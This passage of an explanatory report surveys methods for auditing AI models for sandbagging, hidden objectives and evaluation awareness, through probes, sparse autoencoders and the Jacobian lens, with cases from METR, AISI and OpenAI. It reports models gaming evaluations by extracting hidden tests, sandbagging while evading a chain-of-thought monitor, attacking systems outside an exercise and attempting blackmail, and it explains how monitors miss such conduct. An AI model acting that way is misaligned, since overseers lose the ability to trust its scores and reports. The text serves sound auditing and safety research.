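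A gain after training is weak evidence that a model was hiding its abilities. Suppose 90% of sandbagging models and 30% of honest models gain at least 10 points. A gain that large is then three times as likely in a sandbagging model, which raises a suspicion of 5% to only 14%. These figures are invented, as the game was too small to estimate real ones from.

Testers also can't always train the model. Outside testers often lack the necessary access, and nobody can write an ideal answer for open-ended research. When testers can judge an answer but can't produce one, they can use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good attempts, but this doesn't work if the model almost never makes one.

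### Earlier experiments with passwords and noise

Researchers first used password-locked models to test elicitation, without asking auditors to identify them. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) found that a few good demonstrations were often enough to recover the locked ability, even when they covered only a narrow range of subjects. Reinforcement learning often worked too, but less reliably. The 2025 game confirmed that demonstrations are powerful, though Oak's case showed that they can fail when they come from the wrong subject. The game also added honest models, which revealed the problem of false alarms.

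Noise injection had looked like a way to detect sandbagging without any correct answers. The tester adds small random changes to a model's parameters and measures its score again. The changes should lower an honest model's score, but they may raise a sandbagging model's score if they disrupt whatever makes it hold back. Cameron Tice and colleagues reported in 2024 that sandbagging models sometimes improved, while honest models tended to get worse.

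Taylor and colleagues tried a version of the method on Cedar and Oak after the game, and it worked much less well. They divided the best score with noise by the score without it. The ratio averaged 1.09 on tasks where the models were sandbagging and 1.04 on tasks where they performed normally. For models that had only been told to underperform, it had typically been about 2.

The difference between the two averages was statistically significant, but individual results overlapped heavily. If both sets of ratios followed bell curves with the reported spreads, an improvement of 10% would have a likelihood ratio of about 0.9, which is almost no evidence either way, and an improvement of 20% would have a ratio of about 4. The method also needs many repeated runs, which are expensive for long tasks.

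### Newer methods

In *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms*, Tan, Le and Williams-King (2026) recovered hidden abilities without training, by changing a model's internal activity while it answered. They built sandbagging versions of three small models in four ways. They measured how the internal activity differed between honest and sandbagging answers, then reset that difference to its honest value at a single layer. On three of the four types, this worked in 28 of 33 runs, and half of the 33 runs recovered at least 96% of the missing performance. On the fourth type it failed at every layer, but a second method, which reused the internal activity produced by the password, restored the full ability.

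Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) studied four larger models in *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*. They looked for the attention heads (components that pass information between words) whose links to related heads weakened most when a prompt pushed the model to answer wrongly. Switching off a small share of these heads recovered more ability than switching off randomly chosen ones, and it lowered accuracy by at most 1.25 points when the models answered honestly.

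Both teams needed examples of the same model answering honestly and sandbagging. The auditors in the game had no such examples, because their task was to find out whether a model was sandbagging. But Tan and colleagues found that their second method worked without depending much on the exact password, which could make it more useful to an auditor who doesn't know the password. Neither result shows how the methods would perform in a blind test that included honest models.

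Statistical tests may detect sandbagging better if the tester knows how the model used to perform. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) combines two checks. The first looks for an odd pattern of right and wrong answers, such as failing easy questions while passing hard ones. The second compares the model's ability on 40 questions with its past record. Together they caught 94–97% of runs in which the researchers had told a model to sandbag. The researchers set the first check to flag honest models 10% of the time, so the combination must raise at least that many false alarms.

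Even if a test caught 95% of sandbagging models and falsely flagged 10% of honest ones, a positive result would raise a 5% suspicion of sandbagging to only 33%. A new model that had sandbagged since its first test would also have no earlier honest results for comparison.

A different test could show concealment without recovering the ability. On 100 questions with four options each, a model that doesn't know the answers should get about 25 right by guessing. If it gets only 10, it almost certainly recognises many of the right answers and is avoiding them. Psychologists use the same idea to detect patients who fake memory loss. Cacioli (2026) tried this in *Below-Chance Blindness* on small models told to underperform, but they tended to favour certain answer positions instead of avoiding correct answers. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging*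 (2026) examines that preference as a warning sign, but advises against using it alone.

*Propensities Please* (2026) describes a way to test whether a model is inclined to sandbag. The experimenters give it harmless data-analysis questions and claim that the test measures a dangerous ability. They train the model on invented documents that support the claim and see whether its score falls. A fall would suggest that the model sandbags when it believes a test measures a dangerous ability. It would not show whether the model had sandbagged on any particular real test.

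### Do built sandbaggers resemble natural ones?

Researchers had deliberately planted the sandbagging in these experiments. A model that began to sandbag by itself might be easier to catch. It would probably have to work out when to fail and how badly, and if it did so in its written reasoning, a tester could read the plan. The red team had trained Cedar and Oak so that they did not need this reasoning. Taylor and Bloom also doubt that these two models represent themselves as sandbaggers, which may be why questioning the models achieved so little. A third sandbagger, Willow, was more likely to do so, but it was not ready in time for the game.

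A password lock may be a fairly shallow habit that one demonstration can override. The same model might be harder to unlock if it had a reason to hide an ability, because it could answer well when it recognised that it was being trained and keep failing the rest of the time.

This uncertainty affects how reassuring it is when training recovers nothing. Suppose a tester thinks it 20% likely that a model is hiding an ability, and that 30% of honest models improve after training anyway. If training exposes 90% of hidden abilities, a lack of improvement lowers the estimate to about 3%. If it exposes only 40% of those that arise naturally, the estimate falls to about 18%. The tester can't determine which figure to use from the perfect record on Cedar and Oak.

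There is direct evidence that detection depends on how a model was made to underperform. Noise roughly doubled the scores of models told to underperform but barely raised the scores of those trained to do it. Tan and colleagues' first method worked on three kinds of sandbagger and failed on the fourth. Since results vary this much among models deliberately built to sandbag, they may differ again for a model that sandbags without anyone having intended it.

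The game is a closer match for a dishonest developer who trains a model to hide an ability from inspectors, much as Iraq hid its weapons work before 1991. It may also resemble some accidents, since a developer who tries to remove dangerous knowledge with superficial training may only suppress it, leaving a model that fails the test but still has the ability. One correct demonstration might expose that mistake, and the developer would need to fix it even though the concealment was not deliberate.

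## What a model's internals show about what it conceals

The auditors in the sandbagging game could read every number inside the five models, yet they initially cleared one that was hiding abilities. Researchers have difficulty working out what these numbers mean, but they can rerun a model with one fact changed and see how its output differs. No intelligence agency had comparable access to Soviet or Iraqi planners. Penkovsky supplied documents, but nobody could replay a decision in Moscow with one fact changed.

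A language model turns each word or part of a word into a list of numbers, often thousands long, which its successive layers revise. These numbers are its activations. A model that acts on a secret has to represent it somehow while using it, so the activations may contain evidence of it that doesn't appear in the answer. Interpretability researchers try to read that evidence.

### A model trained to please its graders

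Developers often train a language model using a second model, called a reward model, that scores answers roughly as people would. The main model learns to give answers that score well, so it may learn to exploit any flaws in the reward model. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) gave a model a hidden objective based on this problem in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*.

Researchers invented 52 biases that reward models supposedly have, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. They trained a model on made-up documents describing these biases, then trained it to act on most of the biases. The model also acted on biases that appeared only in the documents, which suggests that it had learned a general aim of pleasing reward models. Finally, the researchers trained it to conceal that aim.

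Four teams had three days to investigate the model without knowing the objective or how the model had acquired it. Three teams could examine the model's internals and training data, while the fourth could only send prompts and read the answers. The first three found the objective using internal features, tricks that made the model reveal more than it should, and searches of the training data, but the fourth did not find it.

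The result is consistent with access mattering, but there were only four teams. If access had made no difference and one team was going to fail, there was a one-in-four chance that it would be the team with the least access. The successful teams also had both the internals and the training data, so the result doesn't show how much each contributed.

### What sparse autoencoders contributed

A single number in a model's activations usually plays a part in many concepts, and each concept involves many numbers. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that tries to untangle them. It learns a large dictionary of patterns, called features, and rewrites each list of activations *x* as a sum of a few of them:

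*x* ≈ *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + *f*₃*d*₃ + …

Each *d* is the pattern of one feature, and each *f* measures how active that feature is. Training penalises both errors in the sum and activity, so most of the *f* values are zero for any given word. Nobody specifies in advance which concepts the SAE should find. After training, a person or another model reads the texts that activate a feature most strongly and labels the feature.

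In the hidden-objective game, an auditor could see which features became active when the model gave an odd answer, then read the training texts that activated the same features. Some of those texts were the invented documents, which described the biases openly.

An ordinary search of the training data could have found the same documents if the auditor had thought to search for reward models. Prompts alone might also have worked. Marks and colleagues suspected that a model trained to conceal information when writing as the assistant might reveal it when made to write the user's next message. This method doesn't require access to the model's internals, but it does require more control over the prompt than a normal chat service gives.

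The documents made the game easier than a real audit might be. If a model picked up an unwanted aim because training happened to reward it, the data might contain examples of the behaviour but no text describing the aim. An auditor would then have to infer the aim from the examples or find it in the activations.

In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, researchers later had AI agents replay the game. A single agent found the objective in 13% of attempts. Agents tended to fixate on early hypotheses, so the researchers ran many in parallel and pooled their findings, which raised the success rate to 42%. Interpretability tools and a search of the training data by meaning were both key to finding the objective. In one run, an agent saw signs in the internals that the model recommended bottled water too often, then tested the idea and confirmed it. The researchers had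 used this game to develop the agents, so the success rates may not carry over to other models.

### Reading the words a model is ready to say

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, used a newer method on the same model, the "Jacobian lens", which translates activations into a ranked list of words. For each layer, they measured how a small change in the activations affects the model's final layer, both at the same word and at later ones, and averaged the effect over 1,000 prompts to get a matrix *J*. Multiplying a layer's activations by *J*, then applying the model's usual step for choosing words, shows which words those activations make the model more likely to say at some point. An older method, the logit lens, skips *J* and applies the word-choosing step directly, which often gives unreadable results for earlier layers.

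The researchers applied the lens just as the model began to answer. They used prompts that touched on a planted bias, prompts that asked the model about itself, and unrelated prompts such as "What is 17 times 23?" In all three groups, "reward" and "bias" were among the lens's top 25 words. Neither word appeared for any prompt in a comparison model trained without the objective. The logit lens didn't find either word in the model that had the objective.

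Given the comparison model, this is good evidence that the lens was picking up the planted objective. But the researchers knew which words to count because they already knew the objective. An auditor without that knowledge would have seen mostly words such as "ai", "chat" and "assistant", with "reward" and "bias" among them. Comparing the lists with those from an earlier version of the model could help, because the new words would stand out.

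### Simple prompts often do better

*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) compared internal and external methods of uncovering three kinds of secret. One kind of model gave hints about a secret word, such as "gold", without ever saying it. Another followed an encoded instruction in its prompt but would not reveal the instruction. A third gave advice suited to a man or a woman while denying that it knew the user's gender. A smaller model, acting as the auditor, had to guess the secret.

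Readings from the logit lens and SAEs on ordinary prompts improved the auditor's guesses in most settings. The same readings from the original models, before the secrets were added, gave almost no help, so the useful signal came from the secrets.

When the auditor asked about the secret directly, prompting tricks worked better than internal methods, partly because a model can refuse a question without retrieving the secret, which leaves little of it in the activations to read. In one trick, called prefilling, the auditor writes the start of the model's answer, such as "My secret is:", and the model continues. Prefilling and the trick of writing the user's message each succeeded more than 90% of the time for the encoded instruction and the user's gender, but nearly every method failed on the secret word.

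*AuditBench* tested a wider range of tools on 56 versions of one model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests. An AI investigator made 16 attempts with each tool to identify each version's behaviour. It ended each attempt with ten guesses, and the attempt succeeded if any guess was right.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
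| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with a helper model writing the prompts | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's message, with the same help | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with the same help | 51.6% |
| Changing activations to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

The last tool did harm because it made models admit to faults they did not have, and the investigator followed these false leads. SAEs gave little benefit overall. With models that were sceptical of AI regulation, they raised the investigator's successes from 1 to 8 in 16 attempts, but two of the prompting tools raised them to 15.

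These averages combine very different results from different models. The researchers had trained half of the models on documents describing the hidden behaviour and half on conversations that showed it. The prompting tools did best on the models trained on documents, perhaps because such a model tends to reproduce those documents when asked to continue raw text. On models trained on conversations and given stronger training against confessing, no tool improved success by more than about two percentage points. How well a tool works on one kind of planted secret therefore doesn't reliably predict how well it will work on another.

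Good internal evidence also did not guarantee a good hypothesis. One group of models cheated on impossible programming tasks by writing code that worked only for the known tests. SAEs showed features related to the format of programming problems, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. American analysts of the Semipalatinsk site also had difficulty getting from good evidence to a good hypothesis.

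Every AuditBench model had a hidden behaviour and the investigator had ten guesses, so these success rates don't measure how often it would wrongly flag a benign model. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) included benign models in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*. A person working with an auditing agent identified all three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and flagged neither of the two benign ones. Random guessing would get all five right about 3% of the time. But the researchers had not trained the saboteurs to hide, so this test was easier than the sandbagging game.

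### What a probe's score means

An SAE looks for whatever patterns are there, while a probe looks for one property that a researcher has chosen. To train a probe for deception, researchers collect activations from examples they have labelled honest or deceptive. They then find a set of weights *w* and a constant *b* that best separate the two groups. The score for new activations *x* is

*s* = *w* · *x* + *b*

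and the formula 1 / (1 + e^(−*s*)) converts it into a number between 0 and 1.

The probe's score depends on the mix of training examples, so it may differ from the probability that the model is deceiving someone. Suppose half of the examples were deceptive and the probe gives a well-calibrated score of 90%. The activations are then nine times as likely in a deceptive example as in an honest one. Where only 1% of cases are deceptive, the same score means the probability of deception is about 8%.

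Most auditors use a threshold and investigate anything above it. Suppose that 1% of models are concealing something, and that a probe flags 90% of those models and 5% of the others. Among 10,000 models, the results would be:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 100 concealing models | 90 | 10 |
| 9,900 other models | 495 | 9,405 |

Only 90 of the 585 flagged models are concealing anything, so a positive result means about a 15% chance of concealment. That is 15 times the chance before the test, which is a good reason to look further. A second test with the same error rates would raise the chance to 77% if its errors were independent of the first test's errors. Two probes trained on the same examples would probably make many of the same mistakes, so a different kind of test would be more useful.

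Raising a probe's threshold for flagging deception reduces false alarms but also makes the probe miss more deception. *AgentDecept* (2026) reports a probe for falsified work by AI agents that does very well on a common overall measure, giving a randomly chosen deceptive case a higher score than a randomly chosen honest one about 98% of the time. With a threshold that flagged 2% of neutral turns, it caught 57% of the deceptive cases. When the researchers raised the threshold to cut false alarms to 1%, it caught only 19%.

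Those rates also measure different things, since the detection rate is for an agent's whole run and the false-alarm rate is for a single turn. If an honest run had 20 turns, each with an independent 2% chance of a false alarm, the probe would flag about a third of honest runs. The probe also read activations from GLM-4.7-Flash as it processed runs by another model, Gemini. It may therefore detect text that looks deceptive to a reader, which is useful for monitoring but doesn't show what happened inside the model that wrote the text.

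### Probes outside their training data

A probe learns whatever distinguishes its two sets of training examples, which may include tone or topic as well as deception. In the sandbagging game, an honest model triggered a probe just by using double negatives.

In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) trained probes to distinguish deceptive from honest arguments written by models of several sizes. The best probes exceeded 90% accuracy, but on the smallest models they did no better than chance. The researchers also looked for a direction in the activations that separated the two kinds of argument, removed it, and repeated the search, finding about 20 such directions in one small model and nearly 100 in some larger ones. With so many signs of deception in these examples, a probe could rely on some that would be absent when a model deceived in another way.

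Auditors can reduce this risk by testing a probe on kinds of deception absent from its training data, and by setting its threshold using ordinary conversations like those they will apply it to. A probe that passes several of these tests deserves more trust than one with high accuracy on a single dataset. But the tests can include only deception that someone has thought to produce.

### A label is a hypothesis

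Researchers' names for features are guesses based on examples. A word from the Jacobian lens seems to need less interpretation, but it can be just as ambiguous, because the same word can appear when a model is being deceptive and when it has noticed someone else's deception. When one version of Claude read search results that an auditor had made up, "fake" and "fraud" appeared in the lens because the model had recognised the trick. In another test, "fake" appeared as a model prepared to present an invented software bug as real.

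A word found in a model's internals also doesn't show that the model will act on it. Gurnee and colleagues examined four stages in the training of a model that learned to cheat on coding tasks. Words such as "secretly" and "trick" appeared on ordinary coding prompts after the model had trained on documents about cheating, but before it had been rewarded for cheating. At that stage, the words might have reflected the documents' subject as much as any intention to cheat.

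Researchers can test a label by changing the activations and checking whether the model's behaviour changes as expected from the label. When a model calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed 21, then 42, then 49 in successively later layers. Replacing the internal 21 with another number changed the answer to match, but only when the replacement was made at around the layer where the lens had shown 21. The same approach works for less precise concepts. In a test where a model could blackmail an executive, removing the patterns linked to words such as "fictional" raised blackmail attempts from 0 to 13 in 180 runs.

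Such experiments are much better evidence than a plausible label. They show that a pattern affects behaviour, although the pattern may also represent things its label leaves out. Analysts of foreign states can rarely run comparable experiments.

Agreement between interpretability tools is weaker support. Gurnee and colleagues had AI auditors use the Jacobian lens, SAEs or a third tool, which describes activations in sentences, to assess 18 claims about a model's thinking. The lens did slightly better than SAEs and matched the third tool in four of six cases. But the correct answers came from earlier research with the third tool, so the test partly measured whether the other two agreed with it. All three tools also read the same activations, so their results are not fully independent.

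### When the auditor finds nothing

An audit can miss a secret that is not active at the time. The lens found no trace of cheating in the coding model when the prompts were not about code. Gurnee and colleagues also warn that a well-practised behaviour may become automatic and bypass the representations the lens can read. The lens may also miss a plan that involves a concept with no single-word name.

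The arithmetic is the same as for aerial photographs. Suppose an auditor reads a model's activations on 50 general prompts, as AuditBench's SAE tool did, and that a secret would become active on 2% of such prompts. The chance that at least one of the 50 activates it is 64%. If the auditor would recognise an active secret half the time, the detection probability is 32%, and finding nothing lowers a 20% suspicion only to about 15%. With 500 prompts the secret would almost certainly become active, but if the auditor's chance of recognising it were still 50%, finding nothing would lower the suspicion only to about 11%.

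Researchers can estimate the probability of detecting a secret by planting secrets in a model and counting how many they find, which intelligence agencies could not do with Soviet missile bases. They can also check many more prompts with little extra compute, since the lens needs only one matrix multiplication per layer. However, planted secrets may be unusually easy to see, because training a model on a narrow set of examples can leave obvious traces in its activations, even on unrelated text.

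For an earlier draft of their paper, Cywiński and colleagues trained two of their three kinds of model only on material related to the secret, and internal methods worked unrealistically well on the secret word. When they mixed in ten times as much unrelated conversation, the advantage of internal methods shrank. A secret that emerged gradually over long and varied training might be even harder to detect, so a detection rate measured on planted secrets is probably too high for secrets that arise naturally.

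## Judging frontier AI models that may know they are being tested, 2025 and 2026

Evaluators of a new commercial model cannot check their conclusions against a known answer, as researchers can in an experiment with planted secrets, and they often have only days before the developer releases the model. The most capable models, known as frontier models, sometimes cheat on tests, which can make them look more capable than they are. They also often recognise that they are being tested, which may change how they behave.

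### Three scores for one model

In June 2026 METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's new flagship model. METR times skilled people on software tasks, has the model attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve showing how the model's success rate falls as the tasks take people longer. The 50% time horizon is the human working time at which the curve crosses 50%. A horizon of 11 hours means that the model succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a person 11 hours, however long the model itself takes. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out that the horizon does not measure how long the model can keep running.

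METR (2026) obtained three figures, depending on what it did with the runs in which the model had cheated.

| Cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures (METR's usual method) | about 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | over 270 hours | – |

METR defined cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task disallowed. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. In others, its interim submissions included code that revealed the hidden tests METR would use to mark it. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same setup.

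A few long tasks largely determine where the curve crosses 50%, so the time horizon depends heavily on how the evaluator scores cheating. For example, a model might make ten attempts at 20-hour tasks, with three honest successes, three honest failures and four cheating runs. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success and 50% if the evaluator discards those runs. The same ten attempts could therefore put the time horizon below, above or at 20 hours.

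Each way of scoring runs in which the model cheated makes a different assumption about what it could have done honestly. Counting them as failures assumes it could not have solved the task, but it may have found a shortcut first. Discarding them assumes it would have done as well on them as on the other runs, which overestimates the model if it cheats mainly when it is stuck. Although breaking into a test's hidden files is itself a skill, counting the runs as successes credits the model with an ability to solve the task that it did not show.

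METR considered none of the three figures robust. Discarding the cheating runs left no data for several informative long tasks, and 270 hours is far beyond the range in which METR trusts its task set. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* compares the result to a scale that shows 130 pounds when someone is barefoot and over 3,000 when the same person wears boots.

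METR still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly better than the best existing models at software and research tasks and could not fully automate AI research. METR based this on other test scores, which OpenAI supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. Like the American estimators who relied on past Soviet behaviour in September 1962, METR could have missed a sudden departure from the pattern, though the other test scores offered some protection.

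OpenAI had to approve METR's report before publication. METR says the review changed none of its conclusions, but acknowledges that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that depended on confidential information. METR advises the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

### What transcript reviews can guarantee

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had the same problem with its hacking exercises. According to AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, every model it analysed sometimes tried to cheat without being prompted to. More capable models did not cheat more often. In one exercise that a setup error had made impossible, a model ran code on an outside internet service to try to reach AISI's evaluation system and triggered a security alert.

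AISI staff read transcripts by hand for all the capability evaluations they publish. As far as they know, no model has cheated undetected in the published results. These reviews should catch obvious cheating, such as searching the internet for an answer, but they cannot guarantee that they catch all cheating.

AISI also uses a language model to search transcripts for cheating. To estimate how often this monitor misses cheating, staff tested it on examples that people had already found. Those examples can't show how well it detects cheating that people overlook. If the two kinds are equally common, and the monitor catches 90% of the cases people would notice and 20% of the rest, it will appear to catch 90% of all cheating but actually catch 55%. AISI treats its counts of cheating as lower bounds.

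When asked, the models did not reliably admit to cheating, and they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. Their chains of thought often contained no reasoning about the cheating.

Sandbagging lowers a model's test score, but cheating raises it, so a score is a lower bound on what the model can do only if the model didn't cheat. Developers often describe scores as lower bounds because better elicitation might bring out more.

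### Measuring evaluation awareness

Evaluators measure stated awareness by searching a model's chain of thought for remarks that it is being tested. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for the successor to GPT-5.6 Sol, includes results from Apollo Research, an outside evaluator. At a high reasoning setting, Apollo found such remarks in 41.1% of samples from Astra and 27.7% of samples from the older GPT-5.5. At Astra's maximum setting, it found them in 50.6%. Apollo, which had only three days for testing, concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about whether the model was well aligned, meaning that it would reliably behave as its developer intended.

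Models show less awareness of being tested when the tests are more realistic. OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its employees' past work and let each model write the next turn. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of these replays and GPT-5.6 Sol's in 2.8%. The rate in the original work was 0.76%, but several models had produced that work, so the comparison is rough.

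If a model is aware that it is being tested but doesn't say so, that awareness may still appear in its activations, which researchers can read with probes and similar tools. Anthropic did this for its Claude Mythos Preview model. hugobowne's summary in *Evaluation Awareness* gives the results for individual turns in Anthropic's behavioural tests.

| Sign of awareness | Share of turns |
|---|---|
| None | 83.0% |
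| Unclear internal signs | 9.4% |
| Clear internal signs only | 6.5% |
| Stated only | 0.8% |
| Stated, with clear internal signs | 0.3% |

Someone who read only the text would have found awareness in 1.1% of turns, while the internal method found clear signs in 6.8%. But the internal method found no sign of awareness in nearly three quarters of the turns in which the model stated it. It therefore seems to miss many cases too, and neither number is a reliable total.

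Anthropic reported that its later Claude Sonnet 5 stated its awareness of being tested significantly more often than earlier models, and that its internal representations could largely distinguish tests from real use. *Claude Knew It Was Being Tested 26% of the Time* reports that a tool that translates Claude's activations into English found signs of this awareness on 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks, but in under 1% of real sessions. Programming problems differ from ordinary conversations, so the subject matter may explain part of the gap.

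### What suppressing awareness changed

Anthropic's researchers have also weakened the internal patterns linked to evaluation awareness to see how the model's behaviour changed. In Claude Opus 4.6, this modestly increased cooperation with harmful instructions and misuse but had little effect on other test results, according to the passage thezvi quotes in *Claude Opus 4.6*. With the later Opus 4.7, Anthropic saw a slightly larger but still modest rise in deception and important omissions.

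The obvious explanation is that the model behaves better when it knows it is being tested. Another, offered by Anthropic, is that the model may recognise misuse partly by wondering whether a request is a test, in which case it would do the same in real use. Researchers could look for the same patterns when real users make harmful requests. If the patterns are usually absent, good behaviour in tests is less reassuring. The experiment may also have understated the effect, because it reduced stated awareness more than unstated awareness.

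Evaluation awareness does not by itself show that a model is underperforming. Most people try harder when they know they are taking an exam. To sandbag, a model must also have a reason to hold back and the ability to do so. If 90% of sandbagging models and 60% of honest ones often recognised tests, finding that a model did so would raise the probability that it was sandbagging from 5% to only about 7%. It would be better evidence if the model scored higher on tests of dangerous abilities when researchers suppressed its awareness of being tested. The Anthropic results described here concern behaviour, not hidden ability.

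Astra can sandbag. When OpenAI told it to underperform on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. OpenAI also told it to hide this from a monitor that read its chain of thought. The monitor caught fewer than 11% of the deliberately wrong answers, compared with nearly 100% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

If those rates applied to sandbagging in general, and the monitor raised no false alarms, finding no sign of sandbagging in GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning would lower an estimated 5% chance of sandbagging almost to zero. The same result for Astra would lower it only to about 4.5%. However, Astra hid its sandbagging in this test only when told to, not when it was merely told that a monitor was reading its reasoning.

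Awareness of being tested can also make bad behaviour harder to interpret. AISI gave Astra simulated hacking exercises in which it could apparently reach the internet. Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs, but in only 2 of 500 when the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly. It often considered, correctly, that the environment might be simulated. If Astra attacks only when it correctly believes the targets are fake, these results are weaker evidence of what it would do to real ones. But in earlier incidents, models from other developers wrongly described parts of their environment as simulated before attacking real systems.

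METR had said in June that it might worry more if a later model misbehaved much less than GPT-5.6 Sol, since the later model could have learned to avoid detection. It found Sol's open misbehaviour partly reassuring because OpenAI had noticed and reported it, which suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse.

In one test, GPT-5.6 Sol attacked a decoy system in 55.4% of runs and Astra in none. Astra also mentioned being tested more often than Sol did, and its reasoning revealed less. Astra may have behaved well because it recognised the test, but better training would produce the same drop in misbehaviour, and OpenAI had changed its training. Good results make it less likely that a model misbehaves openly, but they do not help distinguish a well-aligned model from a successfully deceptive one if both are equally likely to pass. On 9 September OpenAI added a note to its report that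 an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability.

### From "cannot rule out" to Critical

OpenAI grades dangerous abilities under its *Preparedness Framework*. A model rated High must have adequate safeguards before release, and a model rated Critical must also have them during development. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treated GPT-5.6 Sol as High in cybersecurity.

A model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if it can either find previously unknown flaws in many well-protected real-world systems and turn them into working attacks without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a general goal. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it "cannot rule out" this level for Astra. On 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical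 capabilities* (2026), it referred to "preliminary evidence" that Astra might meet the threshold. On 1 September, it concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra met the threshold.

The first announcement relied on a few days of internal tests and on expert assessments. By September OpenAI had much better evidence. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can attack known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome. But those flaws might have been in Astra's training data. In one task it failed to exploit the assigned flaw, then exploited a different published one from memory. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol and used two previously unreported flaws.

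OpenAI's experts also had Astra attack a browser and an operating system. They supervised it for safety but could not give it ideas. After 29 hours it broke into a version of the browser that the experts then realised lacked some of the normal protections. It needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. It also found an unknown flaw in the operating system and used it to gain full control from an ordinary account within 12 hours.

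These attacks are strong evidence because a model could not have memorized a flaw that nobody had published, and sandbagging cannot produce a working attack. They resemble the photographs of missiles in Cuba more than the indirect signs that preceded those photographs. But OpenAI did not date each test, so outsiders cannot tell how much of this evidence it had by 7 August.

It is less clear that Astra can break into "many" well-protected systems, as the first condition requires. Irregular, an outside security company, reported that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But it saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. The two companies may have used different standards for "hardened", and OpenAI let Astra run up to 64 helper agents at once. Irregular's result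 does not disprove OpenAI's success, but it leaves some doubt about how widely Astra's ability extends. OpenAI withheld the names of the products it tested because their makers might not yet have fixed the flaws, so outsiders cannot resolve this doubt themselves.

On 7 August, before it had the final answer, OpenAI was already tightening security, monitoring all uses of Astra as an agent, and pausing internal work that did not meet the new requirements. These precautions delayed parts of Astra's development and release. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the safeguards may also mistakenly interrupt legitimate work, including tasks unrelated to cybersecurity.

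### Biology tests and a laboratory trial

OpenAI also treats Astra as High in biology, which means the model might give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI used human experts' scores to set a threshold for each of four written tests.

| Test | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as correct | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 55.8% | 63.1% | 31% |
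| Errors in published laboratory protocols | 41.4% | 45.4% | 54% |
| Practical knowledge and troubleshooting | 63.3% | 90.0% | 80% |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | 48.4% | 63.5% | 36.4% |

Astra refused some questions, and OpenAI counted those refusals as correct answers to get a cautious upper limit. METR usually does the opposite when models cheat, counting runs that don't show what the model can honestly do as failures. OpenAI's choice decided the third result. Astra answered 38 of the 60 questions correctly, below the threshold of 48, but counting 16 refusals as correct raised its total to 54.

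A language model that answers written questions well may not help a novice who has to handle cells and equipment. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked on tasks that together modelled the production of a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers randomly gave 77 of them access to language models and the internet, and the other 76 access to the internet alone.

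Four people with language models completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five without them (6.6%). The models seemed to help people grow cells, as 68.8% of those with models succeeded compared with 55.3% of those without, although this difference narrowly missed statistical significance. People using the models also got further at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. For another task, the models often gave people the wrong genetic sequences and materials. Both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource.

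The trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not make the whole process easy for novices, but weak evidence that they gave no help. If the models had doubled the completion rate from 6.6% to about 13%, a trial of this size would have had only about a one-in-four chance of finding a statistically significant difference. Hong and colleagues later pooled all the tasks and estimated that the models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

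The trial shows that high scores on biology tests can overstate how much a model helps in the laboratory. But the models it tested were about a year older than Astra, so it does not show how much Astra would help. OpenAI calls its High rating precautionary and says that further laboratory studies might change it.

### When a small probability justifies a precaution

A developer can decide to take a precaution before it knows whether a model has a dangerous ability. Suppose the precaution costs *C* and would completely prevent a loss *L*, and that the probability of the loss without it is *p*. Doing nothing has an expected cost of *p* × *L*, so the precaution is worthwhile when

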